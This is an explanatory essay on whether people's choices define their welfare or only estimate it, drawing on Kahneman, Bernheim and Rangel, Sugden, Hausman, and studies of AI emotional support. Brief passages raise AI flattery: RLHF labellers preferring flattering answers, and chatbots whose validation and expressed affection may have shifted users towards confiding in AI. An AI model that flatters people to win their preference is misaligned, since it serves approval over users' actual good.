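# Do people's choices define what is good for them, or only estimate it?

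## What does it mean for a preference to define welfare, or to estimate it?

Suppose Ruth has a free evening and chooses a comedy over a war film. Could she be wrong about which is better for her? The question is about her welfare, or well-being, which means how well her life goes for her, as distinct from whether the film is good art or whether she is behaving well. Some philosophers and many economists hold that she could not be wrong, because her preference for the comedy makes it better for her. Others hold that how well each film would serve her is a separate fact, and that her choice is a guess at it, usually a decent one. On most evenings nobody needs to decide between these views, but they give different answers when someone else, or a piece of software, turns out to guess better than she does.

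### Preferences and utilities

If Ruth says what she prefers or would choose, in a survey, a rating or a side-by-side comparison, that is a stated preference. If an observer infers her preference from what she actually picks, it is a revealed preference. Under the simplest rule for this inference, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, option X counts as at least as good for Ruth as option Y if she ever chooses X from a set that also contains Y.

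The rule can infer the wrong preference. The same entry describes a dinner guest, Erna, who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were an orange there too. By the rule, her first choice implies that going without is at least as good as the apple, and her second implies that the apple is at least as good as going without, so she must be indifferent. But she wanted the apple and left it for someone else, so the observer has mistaken politeness for indifference. Stated preferences are ambiguous in a different way. An observer can treat Ruth's answer as one more piece of behaviour, like buying a ticket, or as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind, and the answer can be right or wrong only if it is a report.

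Economists represent preferences with numbers that they call utilities, and the word has had two meanings, which Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, pull apart. For the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, utility was pleasure and pain. In modern economics it is the weight of an outcome in a decision, which economists infer from choices and then use to explain choices. Kahneman and his co-authors keep both meanings and add two more, which makes four kinds of utility for Ruth's comedy:

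- Decision utility is the weight the comedy carries in her choice.
- Predicted utility is how good she expects it to feel.
- Experienced utility is how good it does feel while she watches (they also give a formal theory of how to add up the moments).
- Remembered utility is how good she later recalls it having felt.

Their clearest example of a mismatch is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives an electric shock when the patient takes out the toast. The patient gasps, snatches the hand away, forgets, and the next morning is again indifferent between the toasters. The toasters therefore have equal decision utility but different experienced utility, and an observer who saw only the patient's choices would conclude that they are equally good. This thought experiment proves only that the two kinds of utility can differ, and we would need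 evidence to know how often they do in people with normal memory.

Kahneman and colleagues also say that experienced utility is the right standard only where a separate value judgment makes it so, a condition that people who cite them sometimes omit. Hardly anyone would reject that judgment in the toaster case, since the shock does the patient no good. The war film is less clear, because Ruth might have two harrowing hours and still be right to think she had spent the evening well.

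### The two readings

On the constitutive reading, a person's preference or choice makes an option better for them, so Ruth cannot be wrong. Philosophers call this the preference satisfaction or desire-fulfilment theory of welfare. The word "satisfaction" is slightly misleading, because a preference counts as satisfied when the preferred state of affairs comes about, whether or not the person feels anything (Fumagalli 2025, *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*).

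On the evidential reading, a person's preference or choice is fallible evidence of what is good for them, which is a separate fact. The reading leaves open whether that good is enjoyment, friendship and knowledge, or some mixture. Fumagalli cites the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson for the view that the evidence is good only if people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of what benefits them. Either condition can fail. Ruth may pick the comedy because her sister can't stand war films, in which case the choice is weak evidence of what is good for Ruth. Or she may overestimate how much she will enjoy the comedy because its trailer showed all the funny parts.

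Economists have held both views, and they moved from one to the other without much change in method. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2016) traces the change. In 1920, A. C. Pigou thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, but he needed something he could measure, so he used money to measure desires and desires to estimate welfare. Later economists kept this measure but stopped defining welfare as states of consciousness. By 1977, John Harsanyi was writing that the ultimate criterion of a person's good "can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Pigou could thus treat a record of purchases as a sign of welfare and Harsanyi could treat the same record as welfare itself, and a reader could not tell from the record which was meant.

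The two readings differ over whether the comedy is good for Ruth because she prefers it, or she prefers it because she detects that it is good for her. Spinoza took the first, constitutive view in 1677. Heathwood quotes him as writing that "we deem a thing to be good, because we . . . desire it", but adds that Spinoza may have meant value in general rather than welfare. Aristotle thought that desire follows opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry agrees with him. It says that people want to write a great novel because they think doing so would be good whether or not they wanted it, and that they don't think it good because it would satisfy a desire.

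The novel is a favourable example for Aristotle because people have reasons for their ambitions. Choosing a film for the evening is a harder case. If someone asks Ruth why she prefers the comedy, she may say that she feels like laughing, and it isn't obvious whether she is reporting a desire or predicting how the film will make her feel. A prediction could turn out to be wrong, but if she is only reporting a desire, there may be nothing for her to have detected.

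Listing the things that are good for people doesn't help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a hedonist, who thinks that welfare is pleasure, and a desire theorist might agree that pleasurable experiences are what make a life good, but they would still disagree about why. The hedonist thinks an experience is good because it is pleasant, and the desire theorist thinks it is good because the person wanted it. As long as Ruth chooses films she will enjoy, the two can agree that each one is good for her.

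A defender of the constitutive reading need not endorse every choice a person makes. Fumagalli distinguishes three versions of the view. Welfare lies in satisfying the preferences people have now on the actual version, the preferences they can form with accurate information and considered judgment on the informed version, and the preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities on the ideal version. Fumagalli defends the informed version and considers the ideal one untenable. So if Ruth picks the comedy because she falsely believes her favourite actor is in it, a constitutive theorist can agree that she has made a mistake. On the informed version, her mistake is only that she acted on a preference that differs from her informed one. Her informed preference can't itself be wrong about her welfare, because it defines what her welfare is.

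### Where the error goes

Statisticians have a standard way to write down a fallible report, and Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply it to the people who label data for machine learning. An observed response is a true value plus an error. Their illustration is a survey respondent who watched three hours of television a day and who, through imperfect recall, answers two hours on one occasion and four on another. If the true value is how good an option is for the person, the same equation states the evidential reading in one line:

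*report = welfare + error*

The error can be random or it can be a bias, and only random error averages out over many choices. Suppose Ruth's welfare is her enjoyment, and she would enjoy the comedy 7 out of 10 and the war film 6. If her forecasts are off by a point or two at random, she will sometimes pick the war film, but over many such evenings her average forecasts will settle near 7 and 6. If she instead overrates serious films by two points whenever she plans an evening, she will forecast 8 for the war film and pick it every time. A researcher who asked her twice would find that her answers had excellent reliability (the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences and not random error), even though she chose the film she would enjoy less both times.

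Evidence that people misjudge how much they will enjoy things does not by itself show that they choose badly. A person who overrates every film by two points still picks the right one, because the errors cancel. People choose the worse option only when they overrate it, relative to the better one, by more than the difference in welfare between the two. Close calls are therefore the easiest to get wrong, but they are also where a mistake loses the least welfare.

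The constitutive reading has no such error term, because it recognizes no welfare apart from the preference. Only the record of the preference can be wrong, as when Ruth clicks on the wrong title, a clerk miscodes her answer, or an observer mistakes Erna's manners for her taste in fruit. One can write this in the same form, as *report = preference + slip*, but the two kinds of error have different remedies. Careful repetition and better questions will correct slips. Finding a bias about welfare requires a measure of welfare that does not come from the person's choices, which asking her to choose again cannot supply.

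### One hundred choices between two films

Over some months Ruth makes 100 choices, each between two films, and a recommendation model predicts which film in each pair she will enjoy more. Afterwards she watches both films in every pair and records which one she enjoyed more. (All the figures are imaginary.) Ruth's choice matches the model's prediction in 80 pairs, and she enjoys that film more in 65 of them. In the other 20 pairs, she enjoys the model's pick more in 15 and her own more in 5.

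| How the score is kept | Ruth | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Later enjoyment, the 80 pairs they agree on | 65 | 65 |
| Later enjoyment, the 20 pairs they disagree on | 5 | 15 |
| Later enjoyment, all 100 pairs | 70 | 80 |
| Ruth's own choices, all 100 pairs | 100 | 80 |

The model beats Ruth 80 to 70 when the criterion is her later enjoyment, but she beats the model 100 to 80 when it is her own choices. The criterion is the measure that counts as the truth when someone scores a judgment, and it is all that differs between the two results. The facts about the films and how she felt are the same. Any study that compares people with algorithms has to pick a criterion.

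Ruth scores 100 by her own choices because they always match themselves, so no model could beat her on that criterion, however well it understood her. The model scores 80 on both criteria, but scoring by her choices counts all 20 pairs where they disagree as the model's errors, including the 15 where she enjoyed the model's film more. If an engineer retrained the model to copy Ruth perfectly, its score by her choices would rise from 80 to 100, but its score by her enjoyment would fall from 80 to 70.

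If enjoyment is what is good for Ruth, swapping her choice for the model's in the 20 pairs where they disagree makes her better off in 15 and worse off in 5. If her actual preference settles what is good for her, the swap makes her worse off in all 20. Someone who accepts the evidential reading but doubts that welfare is just enjoyment can't tell from the table whether the swap helps her, because in some of the 15 she may have been right to choose a war film she would enjoy less. The 80 pairs on which Ruth and the model agreed also need care, because both picked the less enjoyable film in 15 of them, and a model that learned from choices like hers could easily have learned her biases along with her tastes.

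Developers of AI systems face the same question when they train on preference labels. A preference label records that a person rated or preferred one AI output over another, typically after reading two answers to the same prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses these labels. Developers start with a language model that can follow users' questions. They collect labels and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Then they adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now one of several stages in training, and by Lambert's account it largely shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Because a label is only a comparison, the preferred answer may be false and merely less bad than the other.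 Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, say developers usually assume noisy rationality, meaning that people tend to pick the better option and stray from it at random. They object that people also stray systematically, for instance when the framing of a choice sways them. Suppose labellers reliably prefer answers that flatter them. On the plain constitutive reading, those answers are better for them, and the developer should record the preference accurately and match it. On the evidential reading, the taste for flattery may be a bias, so the developer should look for another measure of whether the answers did people any good and be ready to train against the labels where the two conflict.

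## Why would a person's choice settle what is good for them?

Few people would accept that flattery is good for labellers just because they prefer it, unless they were given an argument. In a 2016 paper, the economist Douglas Bernheim gives two familiar reasons for deferring to people about their own lives. One is the classical liberal idea that a person's views about their life take precedence because the life is theirs. The other is that nobody else can observe how a person feels, so outsiders can only make educated guesses.

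Neither Ruth's private knowledge of her own mind nor her claim to run her own life shows that her choices define what is good for her. Her private knowledge makes her the best-placed judge of whether a comedy suits her, but the best-placed judge can be wrong, and she would lose her advantage if someone else learned to guess better. Her claim to run her own life doesn't depend on guessing well, but it is a claim about who should decide, and a person who has every right to decide can still decide badly. Anyone who thinks that her choice settles what is good for her also needs an account of what "good for her" means.

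### Actual desires and improved ones

Desire theories of welfare supply such an account. They are attractive because they tie Ruth's good to what she cares about, so nobody can call her life a success on the basis of things that don't matter to her. The simplest version counts the desires she actually has. Ruth can still choose badly on this version, because a theorist can count only what she wants for its own sake. If she picks a comedy only because she wants to laugh, and it turns out to be dull, she gets the film she chose but doesn't laugh. But the theorist has no grounds for criticizing her wish to laugh, or the labellers' wish for praise if they want it for its own sake.

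Informed versions, like the one Fumagalli defends, can discount some preferences. A labeller who learned that a flattering answer was false might stop preferring it, and then the earlier preference wouldn't count. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler come close to the ideal version when they describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

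A person improved this much may not have one settled preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control but is otherwise just like an ordinary man named Joe. In a cafeteria, the position of the cream cake on the counter affects whether Joe chooses it over fruit. None of SuperReasoner's improvements guarantees that its position wouldn't affect him too. He knows every fact about the cake, but how much he feels like eating it may still depend on whether he is looking at it. A desire theorist can answer that what is good for Joe is then indeterminate between cake and fruit, or that it changes with what is in front of him. Both answers are consistent, but they give up the hope that enough information would always reveal which option is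 better.

### Defining welfare by choice alone

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, argue that choices can guide judgements of welfare "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else", such as desires. But people choose differently in different settings, so Bernheim and Rangel need a rule for conflicting choices.

In their framework a choice situation has two parts. The first is the menu, X. The second is an ancillary condition, d, which is a feature of the situation that may affect what the person picks but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to her welfare, such as the order of a list or the option marked as the default. C(X, d) stands for the options she is willing to choose in that situation. The analyst also fixes a set G of situations whose choices will count, called the welfare-relevant domain. Option x is then unambiguously better for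 her than option y if she never chooses y when x is available:

x P* y if and only if y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G whose menu X contains both x and y.

Infante and colleagues describe an experiment on coffee mugs that illustrates the rule. Students who received a mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who chose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Suppose one student had given both answers. By Bernheim and Rangel's rule, she is better off with the mug than with any sum below $3.12, and better off with any sum above $7.12 than with the mug. In between, her choices conflict, and Bernheim and Rangel would reach no verdict rather than ask which valuation was her true one.

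The rule can't rank options in a circle, with a above b, b above c and c above a. If it did, a person offered all three would choose nothing, because she never chooses b when a is available, c when b is available, or a when c is available. This would contradict the framework's assumptions that G includes every finite menu and that she chooses something from each. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that, among all rules that never rank another available option above one the person chose within G, this one draws the most distinctions.

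Whether a person's choices conflict depends on where the analyst draws the line between an option and the conditions of choosing it. Someone might choose x over y on a given day but y over x the day before. These choices would not conflict if the time of choice were part of the option. But a planner deciding on her behalf would then face options she had never faced, so her choices would be no guide. Bernheim and Rangel therefore treat the time of choice as an ancillary condition rather than part of the option, and accept that the comparison between x and y has no answer.

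Their position is the barest version of the view that choices define what is good for a person, though an economist can use it without believing that welfare consists of choice. Bernheim later wrote that the economist's notion of welfare may fall short of a philosophical ideal and still be good enough to work with. If it can fall short, welfare could be something other than what the economist's notion describes.

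### Respecting choice without a claim about welfare

Sugden also defends choice, but on different grounds. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he compares his position to financial advice. A 30-year-old comparing pension plans has good reason to want a larger pension because it will give her more to choose from. She doesn't need to know whether at 80 she will spend it on a cruise, social care or a bequest for stray dogs. Sugden wants citizens to judge markets and policies in the same way, by the opportunities they provide, even if people's later choices are inconsistent.

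Evidence that people choose badly therefore doesn't refute Sugden's argument, but the argument doesn't support the view that people's choices define what is good for them either. It gives Ruth a reason to want both films to be available, but it doesn't show which is better for her. Sugden admits that someone who expects to give in to temptation may want fewer options, and that his book was perhaps too casual in doubting that people often see themselves this way.

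Sugden can also accept outside correction if people agree they need it. Most consumers will admit that they don't read all the small print in their insurance contracts, so they might reasonably approve of a regulator that makes the important clauses prominent. Sunstein defends fuel economy rules by arguing that car buyers neglect fuel costs. Sugden replies that his own approach could justify those rules only if the buyers themselves believed they neglected those costs.

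### Preferences as evidence

The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds the evidential reading, that people's choices are evidence of what is good for them but don't define it. As Infante and colleagues report his view, a preference is a ranking that someone reaches after considering everything she thinks is relevant to the value of the options. He thinks preferences are more like judgments than feelings, so they can be mistaken. Satisfying people's preferences still usually improves their lives, because people usually have reasonable beliefs about how each option will affect them and give those beliefs a lot of weight.

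He therefore trusts a preference as evidence only when the person is aiming at her own good, has true beliefs about the options, and formed the preference in circumstances free of known distortions. The distortions he lists include overconfidence, inattention, short-sightedness, conformity, addiction and a bias towards leaving things as they are.

We can more easily use these conditions to raise doubts than to resolve them. The framing changed how much the students valued the mug, so at least one framing distorted their valuations, but we can't tell from Hausman's list whether the mug is worth closer to $3 or $7 to anyone. We would need to know what the mug does for its owner.

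### The pedestrian who looks the wrong way

Bernheim and Rangel give an example of a choice that is plainly a mistake. American visitors to the UK often look only to the left before stepping into the street, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Many are injured and some die. If every choice showed what a person prefers, a visitor who stepped in front of a bus would have preferred being hit to staying on the kerb.

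Nobody believes that stepping into the road was good for the visitor, and most of the positions above can explain why. A desire theorist can say that he wanted to cross alive and misjudged the means. Hausman can say that his inattention made the step poor evidence of what is good for him. Bernheim and Rangel have a harder job because they rely only on choices, and the visitor did choose to step out. They drop that choice from G because they treat a situation as suspect when the person misperceives the available options. The visitor thinks he can cross an empty road, but the road is not empty. They define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that contradicts the person's choices in non-suspect situations. The analyst should therefore look at what the visitor does when he is watching the traffic, which is to wait.

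To find the suspect situations, Bernheim and Rangel allow evidence other than choices. Suppose someone picks x after hearing the options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If they learned that the room was dark, they would trust the choice of x. They would give the same weight to a brain scan that showed damaged vision or, in simpler cases, to a test of what the person knew. Choices still determine what is good for the person, but the analyst decides which choices count by looking at what the person understood. If someone has dementia, most of their choices may be suspect, so Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people with unimpaired judgment instead.

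### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante and colleagues think that repairs of this kind rest on a hidden assumption. The economist treats inconsistent choices as errors and reconstructs what the person would have chosen without them. They call this method "preference purification", a name they take from Hausman, though they acknowledge in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that he does not fully endorse the method. The reconstruction yields an answer only if the person has some way of reasoning that would produce consistent preferences once the errors were gone. They argue that economists in effect picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. No economist has explained how this inner agent reasons, and psychologists can explain people's choices without it.

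The most persuasive example for the objection is a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, in which workers chose free snacks to be delivered a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungry, were more likely to ask for something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, than workers who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The time of day when someone orders is a poor reason to want a Mars bar next week. But that doesn't mean the hungry workers really wanted a healthy snack. Perhaps hunger made the chocolate too tempting, or perhaps a full stomach made it hard for the others to imagine being hungry. Psychology explains both choices equally well, but doesn't establish that either was a mistake.

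Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. If energy suppliers sell an identical product at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff makes such a mistake, because anyone can rank the prices without knowing anything about the customer's psychology. The pedestrian's case seems much closer to this customer's than to the hungry worker's.

Bernheim replies by separating direct judgments, about things a person cares about for their own sake, from indirect judgments, about how to get them. He imagines Norma choosing between a red box that holds apples and a yellow box that holds pears. She has looked inside both, but misremembers the yellow one as holding bananas. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, so she takes the yellow box. Her indirect judgment about the boxes is wrong, and anyone can see this without disputing her taste in fruit.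 Bernheim says behavioural economists have found plenty of faulty indirect judgments and no faulty direct ones. He also denies that he needs an inner agent. He regards "true preferences" as a fiction because he thinks people weigh up the many sides of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question. If their direct judgments change with the setting, his framework does not rank the options.

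Sugden has since conceded that leaving conflicts open involves no inner agent, and that correcting Norma's choice of box may be unobjectionable. He still objects to an experiment by Bernheim and two colleagues in which people valued the same investment under two descriptions, one giving the final payout and the other a rate of return that compounded over time. When someone demonstrably misunderstood compound interest and valued the two differently, the researchers treated the valuation of the stated payout as correct. Sugden points out that investment firms use both descriptions and that neither is more accurate. He also doubts that an ordinary saver has a belief about the payout that an analyst could correct separately from the saver's attitude to waiting for it.

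A saver who can't work out from an interest rate how much they will receive doesn't know what they are choosing, so Bernheim has the better case here. But that shows only that one valuation is ill-informed. The other may have problems of its own that the researchers' test of financial knowledge could not detect.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2021) defends Bernheim and Rangel in another way. She thinks the preferences that matter are the ones a person would reach by ideal, well-informed reasoning from her current interests. Sugden answers that a person's sense of what matters to her may be as sensitive to passing cues as her choice of snack. If he is right, even an ideal reasoner would have no uniquely correct choice of snack, though the pedestrian still shouldn't have stepped out.

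### Choices that people take back

These economists and philosophers are all arguing about other people's mistakes, but Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people identify their own. They studied the axioms of choice theory, rules of consistency that many economists treat as requirements of rationality. A well-known pair of gambles, which Infante and colleagues also discuss, shows how people break one of these axioms, independence.

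In the first question, people choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $500,000, a 10% chance of $2.5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain sum. In the second question, they choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million, and many of the same people choose the chance of $2.5 million. The certain sum is the same as an 11% chance of $500,000 plus an 89% chance of $500,000. In each question, then, both options share an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is $500,000 in the first and nothing in the second. Independence requires people to ignore this shared part, and the two questions are identical without it, so anyone who takes the certain sum in the first and the chance of $2.5 million in the second violates independence.

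Nielsen and Rehbeck first gave participants a financial incentive to report which rules they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The participants then made lottery choices that could break those rules. The researchers pointed out any conflicts and let participants withdraw their endorsement of the rule or change their lottery choices. Many wanted to follow the rules and changed their choices to fit. In their 2019 draft, they concluded that most of the violations in their sample had been mistakes.

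Some of the endorsements may have been shallow. In the online appendix, Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 60% of participants selected all six axioms, but only 39.1% selected all six and none of the control rules included for comparison. So about a third of the people who endorsed every axiom also endorsed at least one control rule. People may also have revised because a researcher had just shown them an inconsistency and they felt they ought to fix it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the existing methods in this field as involving some "education" or "preaching", and raises the possibility that people persist in their violations on purpose because they consider them rational.

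Suppose a participant sincerely says that her first choice was a mistake. Whether a constitutive theorist can agree depends on the version of the theory. If each choice makes its option better at the moment of choosing, she is wrong, because both choices were right when she made them and she has only changed her mind. On the informed version, she may well be right, because she failed to meet her own standard. Her wish to follow the rule is itself a preference, and it conflicted with her preference for a lottery.

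The theorist then needs a reason to side with the rule. Bernheim and Rangel doubt that choices alone can provide one. They argue that a choice about how to choose is just another choice, so giving it priority would require a further choice to support it, and so on without end. Nielsen and Rehbeck's design partly avoids this problem because participants settled the conflict themselves and could abandon either the rule or their lottery choice. It still doesn't follow that their revised choices deserve more weight than their original ones, unless they understood something the second time that they had missed before.

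Perfect consistency also would not determine which choices a person should make. Someone who broke independence in the example could become consistent by going for the $500,000 both times or for the $2.5 million both times. And the experiment could not identify a person who was informed, consistent and happy with her choices but still wrong about her own good, because it did not measure how the choices turned out.

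### Does choosing make an experience better?

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, measured how people's choices turned out. They recruited 1,951 people for three studies on who people want to talk to about their feelings. The first study was only a survey. In the other two, participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or with another participant they didn't know. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them a chatbot or a human partner, told them which they had, and gave them five minutes to chat by text. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. After exclusions, 944 people had shared an experience and rated the conversation.

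Between 63% and 76% of participants in each study chose the AI. They expected it to be much less judgmental than a stranger, whereas people who chose a human expected more emotional support from a human. Among people who chose the AI, those who got it gave higher ratings than those who got a stranger, by 0.72 points for empathy, 1.09 for enjoyment, 1.15 for wanting to continue and 1.22 for satisfaction. Among people who chose a human, the AI did not score significantly higher for empathy, enjoyment or wanting to continue. It scored significantly higher for satisfaction, by 0.52 points, but only when the researchers pooled the two studies. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its result.

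People who had chosen the AI experienced its replies differently from people who hadn't, but the AI seems to have behaved the same way with both groups. When Shi and colleagues had a language model score the replies for empathy, the scores did not differ between the groups.

The design can't show that choosing the AI improved the conversation, because only the partner was assigned at random. People who chose the AI already thought better of it, and they might have enjoyed it just as much if nobody had asked them to choose. To isolate the effect of choosing, a researcher would have to take people with the same preference and let only some of them act on it. The effect may be real, since Shi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people enjoyed an option more when they had picked it, even if the choice was trivial or illusory. If it is real, it still isn't universal, because among people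 who talked to a human, getting the partner they had chosen made no significant difference.

Even if choosing were proven to make conversations more enjoyable, someone who holds the evidential reading could accept that. It would be a reason to let people choose, but enjoyment would still be the criterion. On the constitutive reading, getting one's preferred partner is better however the conversation feels. The two readings have different implications for people who chose a human and got the AI, who were more satisfied on average than people who chose a human and got one. If satisfaction is the criterion, wanting a human was on average a mistake, but if people's actual preferences settle what is good for them, the more satisfied group was worse off.

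### When chance produced the preference

After the conversation, participants said who they would want to talk to about a future emotional experience. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The assignment was random, so the conversations caused the difference. It appeared whether people had first wanted the AI or a human.

Shi and colleagues describe this as exposure to AI making people more willing to choose it again, but most of the gap seems to have come from people warming to strangers after talking to one. Going by the sample sizes in the paper, 67.7% of the people assigned to the AI had chosen it at the start, and that share later rose by only about 2 points. Among people assigned to a human, the share choosing the AI fell by about 17 points, from 62.2%. The two questions were worded a little differently, which may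 explain some of the change.

A fourth, longer study, run in collaboration with OpenAI, had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned personal topics to some participants and non-personal topics to others, and let the rest talk about whatever they liked. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, whether they would choose to discuss them with a human. Because they could say yes to both, the two shares can add up to more than 100%.

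| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Preferences clearly shifted towards AI here. The shift was largest after personal conversations, but it also occurred in the open-ended group, where only about a tenth of conversations were mainly emotional support. Only people assigned to personal topics had a significantly larger fall in willingness to choose a human than the non-personal group. These are stated preferences, and the analysis included fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled.

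A random assignment changed whom some people wanted to confide in and therefore, on the actual-desire theory, what was good for them. Most tastes are partly accidental, so this is less strange than it sounds. Ruth might like war films only because her father did. But the theory gives no way to tell whether the change was an improvement, since confiding in a human was better for these people by their old preference and confiding in an AI is better by their new one.

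An informed-desire theorist would want to know whether the exposure taught people something. It seems to have done so in the five-minute studies. Participants who had wanted a human but got the AI rated its emotional support as highly as people who chose the AI had expected to rate it. Participants who talked to a human found the stranger much less judgmental than they had feared. But each participant tried only one kind of partner, so nobody finished with first-hand knowledge of both. In the month-long study, people whose AI more often validated their feelings or expressed affection were more likely to choose an AI afterwards. This is only a correlation, and it is equally consistent with people discovering a good listener and with people acquiring a taste for flattery.

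Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives no single answer either. If earlier exposure counts as an ancillary condition, the choices before and after it conflict, and neither partner is unambiguously better. An analyst could instead drop the first choice on the grounds that the person had underrated the AI. By the same reasoning, the analyst would drop the first choice of someone who had overestimated how judgmental strangers are, and would conclude that a human partner is better for that person.

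For Sugden, the origin of a preference doesn't matter as long as both kinds of partner remain available. He admits that he has not dealt with one kind of case, in which a new hypermarket shapes its customers' tastes and those tastes spread to the rest of the town. Confiding may be similar. If a person's friends get used to confiding in an AI, they may become less practised or less willing listeners, and she then loses an opportunity through their choices rather than her own.

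Hausman would treat both the old preference and the new one as evidence about what is good for the person. We would have to learn how people fare after they start confiding in an AI to know which is better evidence. Shi and colleagues leave that, and whether people act on the new preference at all, to future research.

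## How far do choices depart from what people go on to experience?

In the 1997 paper that separated the four kinds of utility, Kahneman and colleagues also proposed a way to measure how people fare without relying on their choices. They set out the conditions under which a researcher can add up a person's moment-by-moment feelings into a total for an episode. The researcher can then check whether people's choices, memories and predictions are in line with that total.

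### Adding up moments

The theory starts from instant utility, which is how good or bad a person feels at a single moment. People can report it in real time, for instance by moving a slider. Kahneman and colleagues defend such measurement against economists' objection that feelings are private and so can't be measured. They reply that loudness and warmth are private too, and psychologists have long measured both by asking people to rate them. Feelings also have a natural zero, "neither pleasant nor unpleasant", which people can recognize much as they recognize when water feels neither hot nor cold. Two hands in warm water at slightly different temperatures will both eventually feel that way.

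Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, doubts that this zero stays fixed, since a woman who becomes rich enough to eat caviar may get less pleasure from tuna. That might only mean she now enjoys tuna less. The harder problem is whether she still uses the numbers in the same way. Kahneman and his co-authors concede that ratings probably aren't comparable across very different situations, such as infancy and adulthood.

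A record of instant utility throughout an episode is its utility profile. Three axioms connect a profile to the episode's total utility:

- Adding a neutral stretch of time leaves the total unchanged.
- Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has higher total utility raises the total for the whole, whatever comes before or after it. This is separability.

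Given a technical assumption about continuity, these axioms hold if and only if total utility ranks episodes by the integral

*U = ∫₀ᵀ v(u(t)) dt*

Here *u(t)* is the person's instant utility *t* seconds into the episode, *T* is the episode's length, and *v* converts ratings into values, with *v(0) = 0*. The conversion is needed because ratings may only rank feelings, so a pain of 8 is worse than a pain of 4 but may not be twice as bad. If three minutes at 4 are as bad as one minute at 8, *v* makes the 8 count three times as much as the 4. A fourth axiom, which can replace the third, makes *v* unnecessary. Under this axiom, raising two profiles by the same amount for the same length of time never changes which is better. A one-point improvement is then worth the same anywhere on the scale, and total utility is the area under the curve.

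The proof derives the sum by dividing an episode into equal slices. By the third axiom, which feeling is better in one slice doesn't depend on the feelings in the others. An earlier theorem by W. M. Gorman implies that the episode's value can then be written as a sum with one term per slice. By the first axiom, a minute of pleasure in an otherwise neutral hour has the same value wherever it falls, so the same function gives the value of a feeling in every slice. As the slices get thinner, the sum becomes an integral.

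The order of the moments therefore makes no difference. A comedy with a hilarious first half and a dull second half is worth as much to Ruth as one with a dull start and a hilarious end, provided she spends the same number of minutes at each level of enjoyment.

### Can episodes be separated?

The order of events affects how much pleasure they give. Mitrouchev imagines John, who gets 6 units of pleasure from playing football and then 7 from the beer he has earned, a total of 13. If he drinks the beer first, he gets only 5 from it and then −3 from running around with it in his stomach, a total of 2. Mitrouchev takes this as a problem for separability.

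But the axiom applies to feelings rather than events, and John's feelings differ between the two afternoons. It implies only that a feeling rated 6 followed by one rated 7 is as good as the reverse. Kahneman and colleagues make the same point about a person deciding between a strenuous walk and a book, who will enjoy each more or less depending on whether they spent the morning playing tennis. The profile has to include such effects already.

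This answer preserves the axiom but makes the theory harder to use, because a researcher who has measured the pleasure of a beer on one afternoon can't assume the same number for another. Mitrouchev suggests applying separability only to episodes far enough apart not to affect each other, but even that is a demanding condition. A medical examination may bring a week of dread beforehand and relief when the results arrive, and ratings taken during the examination won't capture either. One of the theory's examples of an extended outcome is a safari in Kenya together with the slide shows and storytelling afterwards, and the axioms don't specify where such an outcome ends. This hardly matters when comparing two ways of spending a minute in mild discomfort, but comparing two careers this way would require recording most of a person's life.

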